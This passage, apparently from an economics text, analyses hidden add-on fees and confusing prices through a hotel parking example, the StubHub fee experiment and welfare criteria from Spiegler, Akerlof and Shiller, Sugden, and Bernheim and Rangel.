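| Myopic guests | Room price | Total paid by a myopic guest | Cost to a sophisticated guest, including trouble | Surplus lost per guest |
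|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | no such guests | $0 |
| 80% | $84 | $104 | $94 | $2 |
| 60% | $88 | $108 | $98 | $4 |
| 40% | $90, with extras openly priced at $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The lost surplus is the effort sophisticated guests make to avoid something that costs nothing to provide. In the first row, allocative efficiency is 100% although no guest knows what the stay will cost. Teaching some of these guests to think ahead creates waste, which grows until half of them have learned.

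Myopic guests can also reduce total surplus by booking rooms they should not have booked. A guest who values a stay with parking at $95 books at $88 and ends up paying $108. She loses $13 and the hotel gains $8, so total surplus falls by $5.

If a law made every hotel show its full price in a way nobody could miss, myopic guests would pay $8 less, but sophisticated guests would be $2 worse off. The gains exceed the losses, but sophisticated guests have a reason to oppose the law. Ko and Williams (2015), in *The Effects of Regulating Hidden Add-on Costs*, found in a similar model that regulation can raise or lower welfare. In their model, price caps never do harm if firms must also disclose their charges, and disclosure never does harm if the caps are tight enough.

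Customers may learn to avoid a charge. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer bank fees the longer they have had an account, and expect any particular hidden charge to fade over time. But new customers keep arriving, and firms keep inventing new charges.

### When more competitors do not help

In Ran Spiegler's *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2006), customers can see every price but cannot process them all, so each customer checks one randomly chosen part of each firm's price list and picks the firm that looks cheapest.

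Suppose every bank charges $5 for each of two services, and every customer ends up using both. One bank changes its charges to $1 and $9. Half the customers happen to see the $1 and choose this bank, while the other half see the $9 and avoid it. The bank still earns $10 per customer. If it has one competitor, its market share stays at one half, but if it has nine, its share rises from a tenth to a half. More competition therefore gives banks more reason to make their charges uneven. Spiegler found that firms in his model respond to additional competitors in this way instead of lowering their average price, so customers gain nothing.

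In *The Market for Quacks*, published the same year, Spiegler considered treatments that have no effect on a patient's chance of recovery. Each patient hears what happened to one previous patient of each quack and to one person who did nothing, and expects the same choice to bring the same result. Patients therefore buy when the person who did nothing stayed ill and at least one quack's patient recovered.

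Suppose one patient in ten recovers and recovery is worth $100. A single quack takes an average of $9 per patient, because 9% of patients hear stories that persuade them to pay up to $100. Ten quacks together take about $35 per patient, because more patients hear at least one success story. Competition lowers the price enough to protect patients only when there are many quacks; fifty together take less than $3 per patient.

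Chioveanu (2018), in *A More General Model of Price Complexity*, found similarly mixed results when firms choose how confusing to make their prices. As the number of firms grows, each becomes more likely to choose complex pricing, and profits approach either their highest or their lowest possible level, depending on how complexity confuses customers.

Competition can also push firms towards prices that are easy to compare. *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods* (Gaudeul and Sugden, 2009) gives the example of a driver who cannot convert gallons into litres and sees three filling stations. One charges £1.05 per litre, and the others charge £4.75 and £4.76 per gallon. The driver should choose the station that charges £4.75, because it is certainly cheaper than one of its competitors, while the driver cannot tell how the first station compares. If many drivers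 reason like this, a station that uses an unusual unit loses customers, and those that share a unit have to compete on price. Customers then have a further reason to trust prices that are easy to compare.

Gaudeul and Sugden describe how some sellers on Pricewatch, a search engine for computer parts, listed a memory module for $1 and then added $40 for shipping. The site responded by capping shipping charges, displaying them in their own column and warning customers about sellers who left that column blank.

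This remedy works only if customers avoid prices that are hard to compare. In the hotel example, the best-informed guests choose such prices, because they know how to get the $88 room without paying for the extras.

### Akerlof and Shiller's general claim

George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that competition normally leads firms to exploit customers' weaknesses. Supermarket queues tend to be equally long because shoppers join any queue that is shorter. In the same way, if firms can make an unusual profit from a weakness in customers, some firm will sooner or later do so. Akerlof and Shiller called the result a phishing equilibrium. One of their examples is Cinnabon, a chain that sells 880-calorie cinnamon rolls in places such as airports, where tired travellers can smell them.

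In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), George Akerlof and Robert Shiller do not dispute the first welfare theorem. They compare people's weaknesses to a monkey on the shoulder that has its own tastes and influences what the person buys. A competitive market may then be efficient at satisfying the monkey's tastes rather than the person's own.

One objection is that an economist cannot tell which tastes belong to the monkey. Many people who buy a cinnamon roll enjoy it and would buy it again, and a critic who dislikes the product can call the purchase a weakness. Akerlof and Shiller anticipated this objection and replied that people make many decisions that "no one could possibly want", citing results such as households that cannot pay their bills, ill health from smoking and overeating, and financial crises.

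The reply is only partly convincing. Nobody wants to be unable to pay the bills, but someone who can't may have made a hundred purchases and be willing to defend each one. We cannot tell from the unpaid bills which purchases were mistakes, or whether a seller caused the mistakes. The hotel example is clearer, because no guest would choose to pay $108 for what another guest gets for $98.

### Two choices by the same kind of buyer

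It is often much less clear than in the hotel example what customers would want if they understood their options. Tom Blake, Sarah Moshary, Kane Sweeney and Steven Tadelis reported one such case in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2021). In 2015 the ticket resale site StubHub randomly divided its users into two groups. One group saw prices that included StubHub's fees from the start, while the other saw the fees, about 15% of the ticket price plus delivery, only at the checkout.

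StubHub users who saw the fees only at the end spent about 21% more than those who saw the full price from the start. They were 14% more likely to buy, and those who bought chose more expensive tickets. Even experienced users were affected. StubHub, which had been showing the full price, went back to adding its fees at the end.

Everybody in the second group saw the full price before paying. Since StubHub assigned users at random, the two groups were alike on average. Some people therefore buy a ticket for, say, $115 when the last $15 appears at the checkout, but would not buy it if they saw $115 at the start. We cannot tell from their behaviour whether the ticket is worth $115 to them, or how much surplus the sale creates.

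Since May 2025, a rule of the US Federal Trade Commission has required sellers of event tickets and short-term lodging to include all compulsory fees in the prices they advertise. The rule does not require them to include optional extras, the kind Gabaix and Laibson modelled.

### Judging a market by the opportunities it offers

Pareto efficiency depends on what people prefer, so it has no clear meaning if their preferences change with how a seller presents the price. Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, proposed judging markets by the opportunities they give people, whether or not those people choose consistently. Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, used a version of this criterion that assumes only that everyone prefers more money to less.

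The market meets the criterion if, in every division of the existing goods that it does not let people choose, somebody would end up with the same goods but less money than under a deal the market already offers them. People then have no grounds to complain that the market denied them a trade they might all have wanted.

Sugden proved that every competitive equilibrium meets the criterion:

1. Take any division of the existing goods and value each person's gains and losses at market prices. What one person gains, others give up, so these values add up to zero.
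2. If they are zero for each person, everybody could have reached their part of the division by trading at market prices. The market therefore allowed it.
3. Otherwise, the value is negative for at least one person. That person could have had the same goods and more money by trading at market prices.

The proof resembles that of the first welfare theorem, but it doesn't require anyone to choose well. For example, Nina mistakenly believed that coffee and rice exchanged one for one. After her mistaken purchase, she and Omar could both have gained from a further trade that left her with 3.5 kilos of coffee and 4.75 of rice. But she could have kept the 3.5 kilos of coffee and 5 of rice she started with. If rice serves as money, the market met Sugden's criterion, because it had already given Nina an opportunity to do better than this further trade, and she had not taken it.

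Sugden therefore preserves the theorem by changing what a market has to achieve. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much it matters that Nina ended up worse off than she began. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the opportunity criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it makes too little use of what psychologists know about people's sense of agency.

The theorem also requires each market to clear at a single price, and the market for hotel parking does not. At $20, the hotels' car parks have empty spaces that cost nothing to fill and that sophisticated guests would pay $5 to use. Gaudeul and Sugden concede more generally that the result depends on people buying at the lowest price on offer. If firms can confuse customers into paying more than that, the defence of markets in terms of opportunity is weaker.

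Lyons and Sugden (2023), in *Transactional fairness in consumer markets*, discuss hidden charges using the imaginary case of Arthur, an 85-year-old with a good pension and a failing memory who keeps incurring bank charges. Competition leads the bank to pass the money on to careful customers such as Bella, a single mother on a low income. Lyons and Sugden think the bank treats Arthur unfairly, even though someone who cared only about total welfare might approve because Bella needs the money more. In their view, a firm should let its customers satisfy normal expectations, meaning roughly correct expectations that most people hold. A hotel may therefore charge a lot for minibar drinks, because most guests know that hotels do so, but should not surprise them with a parking charge.

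### Judging a market by the choices that agree

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) still uses people's choices to measure their welfare, but only where those choices do not conflict. It counts one option as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose somebody buys strawberry jam when it is the only flavour on sale but buys nothing when strawberry is one of thirty flavours. Then neither buying strawberry jam nor buying nothing is unambiguously better than the other.

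An outcome is efficient in this sense if no feasible change would be unambiguously better for everyone. Bernheim and Rangel prove that a competitive equilibrium meets this standard, however strange the customers' choices are, if firms maximise profit and every choice counts in judging what is better for people. They also prove that if people's choices are only slightly inconsistent, the standard gives nearly the same answers as ordinary welfare economics.

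The theorem is less reassuring than it may seem, because the more people contradict themselves in their choices, the harder it is for any change to count as an improvement. If customers contradicted themselves about everything, almost every outcome would count as efficient. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to exclude choices that people made while misperceiving their options. For example, American visitors to Britain may look only to the left before stepping into the road, but this does not show that they want to be hit by a car. Evidence for excluding a choice can come from psychology, neuroscience or a simple test of what the person knew.

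A myopic guest who doesn't know about the parking charge books the $88 room, brings her car and pays $108 in total. If she knew about the charge, she would book the same room and take a taxi, at a total cost of $98 including her trouble. If economists count both choices, neither driving nor taking a taxi is unambiguously better for her, and the $108 is no evidence against the market. If they exclude the choice she made in ignorance, taking the taxi is better for her. The trouble that sophisticated guests go to in avoiding the charge is a loss either way, because their choices don't conflict.

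The StubHub buyers are harder to classify because they knew the total when they paid but had compared tickets using prices that were too low. Whether their purchases made them worse off depends on whether an economist counts this as misperceiving the options.

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden objects to most attempts to correct people's choices in this way because they implicitly assume that everyone contains an "inner rational agent" whose wishes economists can recover. Bernheim and Rangel avoid part of this objection because they never ask what people truly prefer, but someone still has to decide which choices to exclude.

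### Why the problem does not arise in laboratory markets

In laboratory markets the experimenter assigns each buyer's values, so the surplus is well defined even if a buyer behaves inconsistently.

An experiment can measure what hidden charges cost buyers if the experimenters decide what each unit is worth to them, because a loss then can't be explained by saying that the buyers wanted what they got. Steffen Huck and Brian Wallace ran such an experiment in 2010 for Britain's Office of Fair Trading. Participants bought goods from two shops that presented their prices in different ways. Of the five practices that Huck and Wallace compared with plain prices, revealing the charges in stages harmed buyers most.

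The human and random traders in the experiments had assigned values, so the high efficiency of those markets is also no evidence of how well a market serves people who are unsure what they want or whose choices depend on how a seller displays the price.
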